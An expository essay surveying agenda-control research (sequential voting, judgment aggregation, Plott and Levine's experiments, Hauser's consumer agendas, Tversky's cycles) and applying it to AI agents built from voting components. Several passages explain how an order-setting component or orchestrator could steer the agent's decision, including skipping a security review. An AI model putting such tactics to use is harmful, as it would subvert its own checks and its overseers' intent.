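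Suppose the two dimensions in the earlier triangle example are the amounts an agent spends on computing and data. The first component's ideal point is (0.5, 0.87), the second's is (0, 0) and the third's is (1, 0). The median ideal amount is 0.5 for computing and 0 for data, so the agent ends at (0.5, 0) from any default and in either order. The first two components would both prefer (0.3, 0.2), but moving there would require changing both amounts at once.

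This removes the effect of the order, but the way the agent divides the decision still matters. Suppose it votes on total spending, and then on how much more to spend on computing than on data. The components' ideal totals are about 1.37, 0 and 1, so the median is 1. Their ideal differences are about −0.37, 0 and 1, so the median is 0. The agent therefore spends 0.5 on each. This outcome is 0.37 from the first component's ideal point, compared with 0.87 before, but further from the other two components' ideal points. Preferences based on distance are separable under both divisions, so an order test would detect no problem with either.

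When preferences are not separable, it also matters whether the votes are held one after another. In *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces*, de Donder, Le Breton and Peluso distinguish two procedures. In the first, voters settle the dimensions in a fixed order. The second is named after Shepsle and Gerald Kramer, who published on foresighted voting over several dimensions in 1972. It has no sequence and requires a plan in which the level on each dimension is what a majority would choose given the levels on the others.

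### When one part depends on another

An agent can sometimes vote sensibly on one part of a decision at a time even when its preferences are not separable. Suppose a group is choosing a meal, and everyone's preferred wine depends on the main course but nobody's preferred main course depends on the wine. If the group chooses the main course first, each person can vote on it without guessing which wine will win.

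Lang and Xia generalise this idea. They require an order in which each voter's preferences on a sub-decision depend only on earlier sub-decisions. If the agent follows such an order, majority voting on yes-or-no questions picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. If several orders fit the same pattern of dependence, they all give the same plan.

No order meets this condition in the software example. The second component's preference about the redesign (A) depends on the database decision (B), so B has to be settled first, while the third component's preference about the database depends on the redesign, so A has to be settled first. The first component's preference about each decision depends on the other, so neither order works for it.

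For two yes-or-no questions, 8 of the 24 possible rankings of the outcomes are separable, and 12 suit any given order of the questions. If three components had random rankings, all three would be separable about 4% of the time, and at least one order would suit them all about 21% of the time. Real components may share a suitable order much more often, since the reasons one choice depends on another are often the same for all of them.

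Following such an order is enough for myopic components, but not for foresighted ones. Xia and colleagues give an example in which three residents vote on a swimming pool and then on a tennis court. The first resident has separable preferences and wants both, but would rather have only the court than only the pool. If the pool passes, the other two will reject the court, so the first resident votes against the pool and the group builds only the court. Myopic voting would have produced only the pool. A component with separable preferences may therefore still vote differently with foresight than without it.

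Foresight can also make the worst case worse. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 plans. If the order follows the dependencies and voting is myopic, at least one voter always ranks the result 32nd from the bottom or higher, which is already a weak guarantee. But Xia and colleagues show that with foresight, a committee of 221 can choose a plan that every member ranks among the ten worst, even though there are at least 624 other plans that every member prefers. Most agents have far fewer than 221 components, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that foresight always helps.

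### How much the order can change, and how hard it is to exploit

Foresight makes the order irrelevant in the software example only because NN is a Condorcet winner. The earlier choice between a train and a plane, on Monday or Tuesday, has no Condorcet winner. If the components look ahead and settle the transport first, they end up with the Monday train. If they settle the day first, they foresee that Monday would lead to the train and Tuesday to the plane. Two of the three prefer the Tuesday plane to the Monday train, so they choose Tuesday and then the plane.

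The range of possible results grows quickly with the number of sub-decisions. Xia and colleagues show that with three yes-or-no questions, the six possible orders can lead to six different plans, even if all the voters look ahead. With four or more questions, there are preferences for which every plan wins under some order. Their construction for four questions needs at least 158 voters, so it doesn't settle how much the order can change the outcome for an agent with three or five components.

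A component that sets the order still has to find one that serves its goal. Conitzer and colleagues studied how hard this is for a chair who knows how each voter would vote on each issue, whichever other issues have already been settled, and however they were settled. For ten yes-or-no issues, that is 196,830 predictions per voter.

Even with this information, deciding whether any order leads to a chosen plan is NP-complete. The same is true if the chair cares about only one issue, or wants only to prevent a particular plan. Finding an order that produces a chosen plan, or a chosen answer on one issue, can be hard even with a single voter. However, the proof for that case uses a voter who behaves inconsistently and may give the same answer on one issue whether another has passed or failed, but a different answer while the other is undecided.

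The problem becomes easy if all the voters share the same pattern of dependence and each issue depends on at most one other. With separable preferences, every order gives the same plan, so there is nothing to find.

Conitzer and colleagues see the difficulty as an argument for voting on issues in sequence, though they note that their results concern the worst case. When there are few issues, the difficulty offers little protection against a component that can predict the votes. With ten issues, a program doesn't have to try all 3.6 million orders, because it can track which partial plans are reachable. Each issue is either decided one way, decided the other way or still open, so there are only 59,049 partial plans. With twenty issues, there are about 3.5 billion.

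### Judgments that logic links together

Sub-decisions can also constrain one another through logic. Suppose the agent has to judge whether an update changes the login code (p), whether an update that changes the login code needs a security review (if p then q), and whether this update needs a review (q). Its components judge as follows:

| Component | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
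| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each component is consistent, but the majority judgments contradict one another. (As usual in logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false.)

In 2004 Christian List studied groups that handle such judgments in sequence, with earlier decisions restricting later ones. The group takes a majority vote on each proposition unless its earlier decisions already imply an answer. Whichever proposition comes last is then forced, and here the forced answer goes against the majority:

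| Settled last | Final judgments on p, if p then q, and q | Component that agrees on all three |
|---|---|---|
| q | yes, yes, yes | First |
| If p then q | yes, no, no | Second |
| p | no, yes, no | Third |

The order-setting component can therefore choose which component's judgments the agent adopts on all three propositions. To skip the review, it only has to put q to a vote before the agent has settled both of the other propositions.

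In *The Condorcet set*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011) work out which sets of judgments such a procedure can reach. Some order leads to a consistent set exactly when no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same propositions and at least one more. In the example, each of the three reachable sets agrees with the majority on two propositions. The remaining consistent set, which denies p but accepts the other two propositions, agrees with the majority only on "if p then q", so no order leads to it.

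So the order matters exactly when the majority judgments are inconsistent. An agent can check for this by taking all the votes separately before letting any answer restrict another.

Some groups of questions always pass this check. Suppose an agent asks whether a spending limit should be at least $10, $20 and $30. A component that accepts a higher threshold also accepts every lower one, so the majority judgments can't conflict, and together they give the median component's limit.

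Rankings are much less safe. If the propositions have the form "x is better than y", a cycle in the majority relation is an inconsistent set of judgments. Nehring and colleagues note that the options that can come first in a reachable ranking are exactly those in the top cycle, which are also the options that can win under the amendment procedure. They also show that slight inconsistencies in rankings or classifications can make the outcome depend almost entirely on the order, whereas the effect is more limited when a group selects a committee or divides up resources.

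### Trading votes and saving them

Even with separable preferences, the order is irrelevant only if the components vote on each sub-decision on its own merits. The components might instead take turns supporting one another's proposals.

Fischbacher and Schudy (2020), in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, tested this with 225 people in committees of three. Each committee voted on three proposals, each of which gave one member six points and took two from each of the others. Everyone gained two points if all three passed, but each proposal was bad for a majority. Selfish members who look ahead would reject all three in any order. In the last vote, two members would have no reason to give up points, even for someone who had helped them earlier. Knowing this, members would have no reason to help in the earlier votes either.

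In some groups a chair chose the order, and in others a computer chose it at random. The votes were either public or secret. The table gives the share of members who voted for a proposal that cost them points, followed by the average number of proposals that passed:

| Order set by | Votes | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal | Proposals passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Public | 75% | 51% | 28% | 2.16 |
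| Computer | Public | 67% | 40% | 15% | 1.75 |
| Chair | Secret | 45% | 32% | 20% | 1.53 |
| Computer | Secret | 35% | 22% | 10% | 1.14 |

Early proposals did better in all four conditions. Members whose own proposals were still to come had a reason to support other members' proposals. Once their own had passed, their only reason to do so was to return a favour.

Chairs took advantage of this by putting their own proposal first 61% of the time and last 8%. The other members did little to punish them. When votes were public, members whose proposals came last supported the opening proposal 60% of the time if it was the chair's and 76% if it was another member's. But members whose proposals came second supported it 87% of the time if it was the chair's and 63% if it was another member's. The 63% figure comes from a small group, since few chairs put their own proposal last.

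Within an agent, this kind of influence requires memory. Subagents that keep a record of earlier votes might return favours, especially if they can see how each of the others voted. Hiding individual votes could therefore reduce the influence of the component that sets the order, but in the experiment it also meant that fewer mutually beneficial proposals passed.

Casella studied storable votes, a system with a bonus vote that counts for a fixed number of ordinary votes. Under this system, a component can get its way on what matters most to it without favours from others. One might expect a chair to hold back a favourite proposal until the rest of the committee had used their bonus votes on other proposals.

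But members don't know one another's preferences in this model, and there is always an equilibrium in which each member uses the bonus vote on the proposal that matters most to them, regardless of the order. In other equilibria, the other members can tell from the chair's order which proposals the chair will not use the bonus vote on. They can then avoid competing with the chair, but Casella found this has very little effect on their expected payoffs.

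With an even number of voters, some value of the bonus vote always improves on simple majority voting in this model. With an odd number n and T proposals, Casella proves that an improvement is possible if the strength of feeling a voter expects to have about their most important proposal is more than T(n + 1)/(T(n − 1) + 2) times the average strength. If all strengths between zero and some maximum are equally likely, this condition holds for five voters but not for three, where the two quantities are exactly equal. The condition is not necessary, so a bonus vote may still help an agent with three components.

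A bonus vote can solve the problem in both three-voter examples. Suppose it adds two votes to a voter's ordinary one. In Kadane's tax example, each voter would use it against their own tax, so every proposal would fail by three votes to two and nobody would lose forty cents. In Fischbacher and Schudy's committees, each member would use it for their own proposal, so all three would pass by three votes to two and everyone would gain two points. The order would make no difference in either case, and nobody would benefit from using the bonus vote elsewhere. The agent can keep count of the votes itself, so the components don't need to remember earlier decisions, but they need to know which proposals are coming to decide where to use the bonus vote.

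## What Plott and Levine's experiments found in groups

To predict where an agenda will lead, a planner has to know how the voters choose between sets of options. The theory of sub-decisions usually assumes an answer. In the 1970s Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried to measure how voters make these choices, and to find out whether a planner who knew this could pick a group's decision in advance. In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and Plott (1975) argued that the agenda is a major influence on what a group chooses, and that this influence is regular enough to model mathematically. They later published the material as two articles, *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (Levine and Plott, 1977) for lawyers and *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) for economists.

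### Three ways to choose between two sets

Their agendas split the remaining options into two sets at each vote. They assumed that a voter facing two sets follows one of three rules:

- Seek the best: vote for the set that contains your favourite remaining option.
- Avoid the worst: compare the worst option in each set, and vote for the set whose worst option you like better.
- Compare averages: vote for the set with the higher average payoff, as if every option in it were equally likely to win.

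A voter can apply the first two rules with only a ranking of the options, but needs to know the payoffs to apply the third. All three are reasonable for a voter who has no idea how the later votes will go, and none of them involves predicting those votes.

Plott and Levine treated each voter as following one of these rules, drawn at random. The probability that a voter backs a set is then the sum of the probabilities of the rules that favour that set.

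The four-option example shows how this works, using the scores given earlier for its three voting components. Suppose the first vote is between {z, w} and {x, y}. Under every rule, the first component votes for {z, w} and the second for {x, y}, so the third decides. Its favourite option, y, and its worst, x, are both in {x, y}, and its average score is 5.5 for {z, w} and 5 for {x, y}. It therefore votes for {x, y} only if it seeks the best, which we can suppose has a probability of 70%. The next vote is between single options, where the three rules always agree, and x beats y while z beats w. This agenda therefore produces x with a probability of 70% and z with a probability of 30%.

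Now suppose that seven people hold each ranking, which makes a group of 21. {x, y} needs 11 votes to win and has seven for certain, so it needs at least four of the seven people with the third ranking. If each of them has a 70% chance of seeking the best, independently of the others, {x, y} wins 87% of the time. The larger group is more predictable because individual variation partly averages out. An agent with only three components gets little of this averaging.

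One of the laboratory agendas first set {A, B} against {C, D, E}, then C against {D, E}, and then D against E. Option D wins only if the group chooses the side containing D in all three votes. If the probabilities of those choices were 90%, 80% and 95%, and the votes were independent, D would win 68% of the time. A planner who wants D can calculate this probability for every possible agenda and choose the agenda that makes it highest.

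### The flying club

Plott and Levine had a practical interest in agendas because they belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft, and they had a favourite. The club asked them to devise an orderly voting procedure. They report that earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and that the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote.

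Plott and Levine designed an agenda to produce the fleet they wanted. They had rough information about the other members from discussions at earlier meetings and from knowing people personally.

The members voted on the fleet one question at a time, following the agenda. They chose a fleet of seven planes by 14 votes to 6. Next, 13 members voted for two secondary planes to supplement the main fleet. The members split 10 to 10 on the question of type, so the club's board also had a part in the result. The chairman tried to change the order of the questions, but the club still ended up with the fleet the planners had aimed for.

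Afterwards Plott and Levine sent the members a questionnaire asking for more detail about their preferences. The answers showed that another fleet was the Condorcet winner. A majority would have chosen it over the selected fleet in a direct vote, but the agenda did not include one. In the software example, myopic components eliminated their Condorcet winner in the same way, at the first question.

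The case has some obvious gaps as evidence. The club voted under only one agenda, so nobody can be sure what another would have produced. The tie and the board's involvement make it harder to credit the agenda with the whole result. The planners were also members, and on a tied question their votes may have mattered as much as the order did. The Condorcet winner is based on answers that members gave after the decision, when some may have changed their minds. But unlike most laboratory groups, the members had real money and flying time at stake.

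### Four groups in the laboratory

Plott and Levine ran experiments partly to find out whether the club's decision had been an accident. They used pilot groups to estimate how often people follow each of the three rules, and then used the estimates to design four agendas, each with its own target.

Each agenda went to a different group of 21 people, who had to choose one of five options. The experimenters paid each member according to the option the group chose. The amounts differed from person to person, so members had conflicting preferences, but all four groups had the same set of payoffs. In direct votes, option A would have beaten each of the others, and E would have lost to each of them. B, C and D formed a cycle in which B beat C, C beat D, and D beat B.

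With these payoffs, A is the Condorcet winner, so voters with full foresight should end up with A under all four agendas.

Three of the four groups chose the planners' target. The target was not A on most of the agendas, so at least two of these groups chose an option that would have lost to A in a direct vote.

The fourth group chose A instead of its target. It was also the only group that held a straw vote on a later stage of the agenda, and the vote showed that many members disliked the same option. Knowing this can change how members compare sets. A member who avoids the worst will reject a set because of one terrible option in it, but has much less reason to do so after learning that others dislike that option too and that it will probably lose as soon as it comes up.

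Plott and Levine concluded that within some range of circumstances, a planner can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They added that nobody yet knew the limits of that range, and that their model of why agendas work needed improvement. For example, the winning side in their experiments tended to win by more than the model predicted.

A sceptic could argue that the results depended on how little the participants knew about each other's preferences. Looking ahead requires some idea of what the other voters want, and the participants knew only their own payoffs. They could talk, but an assistant chaired the discussion, and the rules banned threats and promises of payment. Members could describe their preferences only in general terms, without naming amounts. In three groups, the rules also banned straw votes on later stages. The members therefore had little more than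 rules of thumb to go on. When one group got better information, it acted as voters who look ahead would be expected to. On this view, the planners' power came as much from limiting what members could learn as from setting the order of the votes.

The sceptic is probably right about the need for ignorance, but one straw vote in one group can't prove it. Even if an agenda had an 80% chance of working in each group, there would be a 59% chance of it failing in at least one of four groups. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to run the same agenda many times, with and without a straw vote.

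The experiments had 84 participants, but the sample is only four groups because each group made a single decision. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation for the successes. If each group had picked one of the five options at random, three or more would have picked their target option only 2.7% of the time.

The payoffs also made the planners' job easier because B, C and D form a cycle. Once A is out, any of the three can win, depending on which two meet first. Without a cycle, the planners would have had less choice among them. A can lose only in a vote between sets, when enough people judge the set that contains A by something other than its eventual winner. The cycle does not defeat A, since A beats every member of it.

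### What happens when members can talk

In *Communication and Agenda Influence*, Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) accepted part of the criticism, acknowledging that the earlier experiments had severely restricted conversation and that several theories predicted a weaker agenda effect in groups that could talk more. They therefore designed a new experiment to encourage discussion. Its agenda, like the club's, settled one part of the decision at a time.

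The agenda was still the main influence on the result, so conversation alone is not enough to protect a group. The straw vote may have worked better because it gave the fourth group a count of the votes on a later stage. People can discuss their tastes at length without learning which option will win the next vote.

### Control through other procedures

Later experiments tested whether other parts of a procedure give similar control. Their results can be compared with those of a 1978 study by Morris Fiorina and Plott, in which any member of a five-person committee could propose a point on a two-dimensional grid. When there was a Condorcet winner, few committees chose exactly that point, but most ended near it. When the experimenters moved one member's ideal point slightly so that there was no Condorcet winner, the results still clustered in much the same region. Under McKelvey's theorem,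 majority votes can lead almost anywhere in that case, but they didn't in these committees, where no one was choosing the proposals for that purpose.

Roger Kormendi and Plott then gave one member of such a committee the sole power to offer or block proposals. In theory, this stabilizes every point on the line between the old Condorcet winner and that member's ideal point. Outcomes fell close to this line, and when a different member had the power, they fell close to that member's line instead.

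This control had limits. In 1984, Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller reported experiments in which a setter made proposals to voters who knew only their own payoffs. The setters did better than they would have under an open agenda, but they offered the others considerably more than they had to. In a separate experiment with a convener, eight out of ten small committees chose a fair outcome over the one that theory predicted. A component that ranks options by a fixed criterion does not take fairness into account unless its designers build that in.

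The experiments in Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* (2017) went furthest. Ten people had to choose one of fifteen options. The designer divided them into two subcommittees of five and gave each seven options. The fifteenth option, which everyone ranked last, was the default. Each subcommittee chose one option, and all ten people then voted between the two.

One of their arrangements was meant to make an option called K win. In the full group, K would have lost by six votes to four to both A, the Condorcet winner, and B. The designer put all three options in the same subcommittee and picked five members who preferred K to A and to B by three votes to two. K also beat the subcommittee's four other options. The other subcommittee's members and options favoured N, which K could beat by six to four in the final vote. K won all six times the experimenters ran this arrangement.

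Across five such targets, the full group chose the designer's target in 27 of 30 decisions. The method works only if the subcommittees stay separate. Otherwise, members of one could trade their support for a better result in the other, or vote with the final contest in mind. In the experiment, partitions separated the participants and the rules banned discussion. Across this experiment and a second version of it, participants voted for the option they preferred 94.5% of the time. Most of the exceptions were votes to keep the default, and these never blocked a change.

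In the experiments in Eavey and Miller's *Subcommittee Agenda Control* (1995), agenda setters who controlled different parts of a decision bargained with one another, which is a reason to doubt that such separation would last without enforcement.

In the second version of Plott and Merlob's experiment, the designer needed less information. Only the subcommittee's chair could second a proposal, so the designer just had to appoint a chair whose favourite was the target. The full group then chose the target in 10 of 30 decisions, close to the 12 the theory predicted. The chair could keep the subcommittee at the target once it got there, but could not force a majority to move there. If the subcommittee reached A first, no majority would vote to leave it.

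Of the 20 participants, 55% thought the first version was fair, and 80% thought its results accurately reflected the members' preferences. For the version with a powerful chair, the figures were 15% and 25%. Participants were suspicious of the chair's visible power, but many accepted the first version, which gave the designer far more control. This suggests that asking an agent's components or users whether a procedure looks fair would be a poor way to detect agenda control.

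These results come from two groups of students at the California Institute of Technology. Each group made many decisions, so the results are less independent than results from 30 separate groups would be. The designer also chose who voted on what, which gave the designer more power than someone who only sets the order. But an orchestrator may have that power too, if it decides which components evaluate which candidates.

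### Which of these conditions an agent might share

The condition most likely to carry over to a single agent is that participants don't know one another's rankings. A worker in ODSA has less information about the others than Plott and Levine's participants could get from a chaired discussion. Models that debate in a shared conversation are closer to the groups that Cohen and colleagues studied. Each model has access to the others' arguments, but the conversation may still not show which option would win unless someone counts votes.

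Many agents also control procedure more tightly than the experimenters did. The club's chairman could try to change the order of the questions, but if a program lets only the orchestrator choose the next comparison, no other component can try to change the order. Plott and Merlob had to use partitions to keep subcommittees separate, whereas model calls without shared memory are normally separate already.

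It is less clear which voting rules the components would follow. A scoring program may always compare sets by their averages, in which case anyone who can read its code can predict its vote with certainty. A language model's choice between two sets may depend on how the prompt describes them. Plott and Levine estimated their probabilities from people, so a planner would need new estimates for a language model. Errors in those estimates would matter more with three components than in a group of 21. If the agent compares only single options, the three rules all give the same vote, and Plott and Levine's model adds nothing to the majority relation.

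An agent could easily hold a straw vote by collecting a full ranking from every component before the first real vote. But a component that votes by a fixed criterion can't use that information, and Eckel and Holt's subjects voted myopically at first even when they knew one another's preferences. The component that sets the order could also use the rankings. Plott and Levine had to piece together the club members' preferences from meetings and personal acquaintance, but a straw vote would give the order-setting component complete rankings if it could read them.

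## Order effects in one person's choices

Committees give only indirect evidence about a single agent. A person who chooses in stages, such as a tourist who picks a price range and then a restaurant, is a closer case. Hauser (1986), in *Agendas and Consumer Choice*, worked out when the stages change what the person is likely to choose.

In Hauser's top-down agendas, as in Plott and Levine's, a person chooses between sets of options and then within the winning set. In his bottom-up agendas, the person picks the best option from each set and then compares those winners, as in a knockout bracket. Hauser suggests that people work bottom-up when they know the options well, and top-down when they don't or when finding out more would take a lot of effort. A long-time resident can compare the town's best Chinese restaurant with its best American one, while a tourist has to start with the type of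 food.

Hauser's models give the probability of each choice, because people often choose differently when they face the same pair again. The simplest is the constant ratio model, in which each option has a fixed score and the person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total. This model handles similar options badly. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose a Honda Accord or a Buick Skyhawk. If a second, almost identical Accord is added, the model gives each car a one-third chance, so the predicted probability of buying an Accord rises from 50% to 67%.

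Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects in 1972 as a model of how people choose among options. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, and each aspect has a weight. The person picks an aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and rules out every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option is left, ignoring any aspect that all the remaining options share.

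### How a grouping can help a weak option

One of Hauser's examples is a market with four televisions, which are either colour or black-and-white and either consoles or portables. Suppose colour has a weight of 0.251, black-and-white 0.249, console 0.499 and portable 0.001. (The weights come from another of his examples.)

In a free choice, the person can choose the black-and-white portable in two ways. They may pick "black-and-white" first and then "portable", with probability 0.249 × 0.002, or "portable" first and then "black-and-white", with probability 0.001 × 0.498. The total probability is about 0.001.

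Now suppose the person must first choose between two sets, one with the colour console and the black-and-white portable, and the other with the remaining two televisions. Hauser assumes that the probability of choosing a set is the sum of its members' probabilities in a free choice. For the set with the black-and-white portable, that is 0.502. The two televisions in that set have no aspect in common, so the portable wins if the person picks either "black-and-white" or "portable", which has a probability of 0.25. Its overall chance of being chosen is now about 0.125.

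| Television | Free choice | With this agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Colour console | 50.1% | 37.6% |
| Black-and-white console | 49.7% | 37.3% |
| Colour portable | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Black-and-white portable | 0.1% | 12.5% |

In a free choice, someone who picks "black-and-white" must still choose between two televisions, and almost always chooses the console. The agenda puts that console in the other set, so picking "black-and-white" is now enough to select the portable.

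If the person instead chooses between colour and black-and-white first, and then between console and portable, the agenda has no effect. The person chooses the black-and-white pair with probability 0.498 and then the portable with probability 0.002, so the probability of choosing the black-and-white portable is again 0.001.

Hauser proves that a top-down agenda leaves elimination by aspects unchanged, whatever the weights, in only two situations. In the first, the options form a tree, such as cars divided into Japanese and American and then by maker, and the agenda doesn't cut across the branches. Tversky and Shmuel Sattath had shown in 1979 that such agendas have no effect. In the second, the options cover every combination of certain features, as the televisions do, and the agenda splits them by those features.

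The constant ratio model is the only rule that no top-down agenda can affect, but a bottom-up agenda can still change its result. Suppose one option has a score of 3 and three others have a score of 1. In a free choice, the strongest option has a 50% chance of being picked. In a bracket, it has a 75% chance of winning each of two rounds, so its overall chance is 56%. The order can therefore affect an agent that picks at random in proportion to the scores, but not one that always picks the option with the highest total score.

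Hauser proves that, for four options like the televisions, pairing the weakest with the strongest in a top-down agenda always helps the weakest under elimination by aspects. Other weak products may not gain from sharing a set with a stronger rival, although he says marketing folk wisdom holds that a product with a low market share always gains from comparison with a leading one. In one example, he changes the weights to 0.03 for colour, 0.01 for black-and-white, 0.81 for console and 0.15 for portable, and the person judges each set by the total weight of its aspects. The same agenda then raises the black-and-white portable's chance from 4% to 8%, but cuts the colour portable's from 12% to 9%.

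An agenda can even lead someone to choose an option that is plainly worse than another. Suppose one tour company offers Japan on Japan Air Lines with free drinks, or Japan on Northwest Orient. A second company offers Japan on Japan Air Lines without the drinks, or Hong Kong on Northwest Orient. Someone using elimination by aspects to choose freely among all four trips would never pick the Japan Air Lines trip without drinks, because the first company offers the same trip with them.

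But suppose the person chooses the company first and considers only what each offers that the other doesn't. They then compare free drinks (weight 0.001) with Hong Kong (weight 0.05), so they choose the second company 98% of the time. Next, they choose Japan over Hong Kong about 95% of the time, so they end up on the Japan trip without free drinks 93% of the time. If the second company stopped offering Hong Kong, nobody would choose that company. Hauser points out that this behaviour can make sense for someone who wants to keep both destinations open until later.

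### Making the easy comparison first

In a bottom-up agenda, the outcome depends on which feature the person compares first. Suppose colour has a weight of 0.4, black-and-white 0.1, console 0.3 and portable 0.2. Colour is the easier comparison, because the person chooses a colour television over an otherwise identical black-and-white one 80% of the time, but a console over an otherwise identical portable only 60%.

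| Television | Free choice | Colour compared first | Console and portable compared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour console | 48.0% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| Colour portable | 32.0% | 35.2% | 27.2% |
| Black-and-white console | 12.0% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| Black-and-white portable | 8.0% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

When the person compares colour first, a colour television has an 80% chance of reaching the final from each half of the bracket. If only one does, it is still more likely than not to win. When the person starts with console against portable, the final is always between a colour and a black-and-white television, so colour has only one chance to win. The finalists may also differ in the other feature, which reduces the advantage of colour.

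Hauser proves that this pattern holds generally for four options of this kind. Making the easy comparison first helps the two options that were already stronger, and making the hard one first helps the two weaker ones. Pairing the best option with the worst in the first round, as sports tournaments often do, never helps the best option more than starting with the easy comparison. With these weights, this pairing gives the colour console a 47.6% chance, slightly less than in a free choice.

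These are theorems about models, and Hauser did not test the agendas on shoppers. He reports that Tversky and Sattath's model of stage-by-stage choice matched people's choices among celebrities, political parties, academic disciplines and shades of grey. These results support the model, but they do not measure how much an imposed agenda can change a real person's choices.

### Whether one person's preferences can cycle

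Most of the voting results depend on a cycle, and it is not obvious that one person's preferences ever contain one. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a sensible-looking rule that would produce one. An employer cares most about intelligence and chooses the applicant with the higher test score, unless the scores differ by 3 points or less. Because the test is unreliable, the employer ignores differences that small and chooses the more experienced applicant. Suppose three applicants score 120, 123 and 126, and those with lower scores have more experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but prefers the third to the first because their scores differ by 6 points.

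To see whether people behave this way, Tversky used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning as a black sector on a disc, without a number, so a difference of 1/24 was easy to overlook. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning. He screened 18 students, kept the eight who showed this pattern, and had them choose between the gambles in each pair 20 times over five weeks.

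For six of the eight participants, the options they chose more often in each pair formed at least one cycle. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

Someone who controlled the order of the choices could have strongly influenced the first participant's final pick. Suppose the gambles enter one at a time, each against the previous winner, and each choice is independent, with the probabilities that Tversky recorded. The order e, d, c, b, a then ends in a about 70% of the time and in e only 3% of the time. Moving e to the end raises its chance to 76%. Some of this effect would occur without the cycle, because late entrants would have an advantage even if the participant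 tossed a coin for each choice. But moving an option from first to last would then raise its chance only from 6% to 50%.

### The dispute over Tversky's result

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that data like these don't show cyclical preferences. They imagine an advisor who always picks the meeting place closest to where she is teaching. On Mondays she ranks the alumni centre first, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays her ranking is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. This is Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but over many weeks her choices form a cycle. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, and does the same for the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni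 centre.

They therefore propose a different test. Write P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x over y. If a person has some consistent ranking at every moment, even one that keeps changing, then for any three options

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The advisor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Someone who chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z 70% of the time fails, even though their majority choices fit the ranking x, y, z. That person must hold the first two preferences together at least 80% of the time, and would then also have to prefer x to z, which is more often than the 70% observed.

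When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, six broke the inequality at least once, but only one broke it by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, updating the prizes and adding two sets of gambles. One student broke the inequality significantly for both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did for gambles with prizes such as coffees or film rentals. In simulations of people whose choices could not come from changing rankings, the test detected this 77% of the time on average, so a lack of data is probably not the only reason there were so few significant violations.

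Birnbaum (2011) continued the argument in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, comparing their method with a rival one. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many participants' majority choices still formed the predicted cycles.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) introduced response times as evidence on whether cycles are mistakes. People usually take longer over a choice when they are close to indifferent, which is also when they make most mistakes. If cycles were just mistakes, most of them should include at least one slow choice. In one of the paper's two datasets, participants' majority choices formed about 21% of the possible cycles, and 54% of those cycles contained only fast choices. In the other, the figures were 15% and 90%.

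Response times alone would not rule out someone like Jim's advisor, who could answer instantly on any day, but their full method also uses choice frequencies. They prove that transitive preferences can't produce the cycles it identifies, even if the preferences change and the choices include random errors. The method still identified many cycles. In the most common kind, which resembles Tversky's, people accept a series of small trade-offs and then reverse them all in one large trade-off.

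For agenda control, whether the person's ranking can change between comparisons matters more than whether a cycle is genuine. If Jim's advisor makes all her comparisons on one day, she ends up at the nearest place whatever their order. If Jim spreads them over several days, he can choose the result. To meet at the coffee shop, he asks her on Monday to choose between the alumni centre and the library. She picks the alumni centre, and on Friday he asks her to choose between it and the coffee shop. To meet at the library, he asks her on Friday to choose between the coffee shop and the alumni centre. She picks the coffee shop, and the following Wednesday he asks her to choose between it and the library. An agent that makes each comparison in a separate model call could be open to the same tactic if its ranking varies from call to call.

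Cycles seem uncommon when the options aren't designed to produce them. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 people made fully transitive choices within every group of comparisons between ways of dividing a budget. Even options designed to produce cycles often fail to produce stable ones. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* tested for cycles predicted by majority rule and by regret theory, in which people try to avoid regretting a choice. Very few participants repeated a cycle when given the same choices again.

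### Counting attributes like votes

May's majority rule is still a plausible way for a person to choose. Zhang, Xiao and Hsee (2006), in *The majority rule in individual decision making*, apply it to cues, which can be attributes or pieces of advice. Their four studies support the view that people use the rule more when the format of the information or the kind of response encourages them to compare options one cue at a time than when they form an overall impression of each option.

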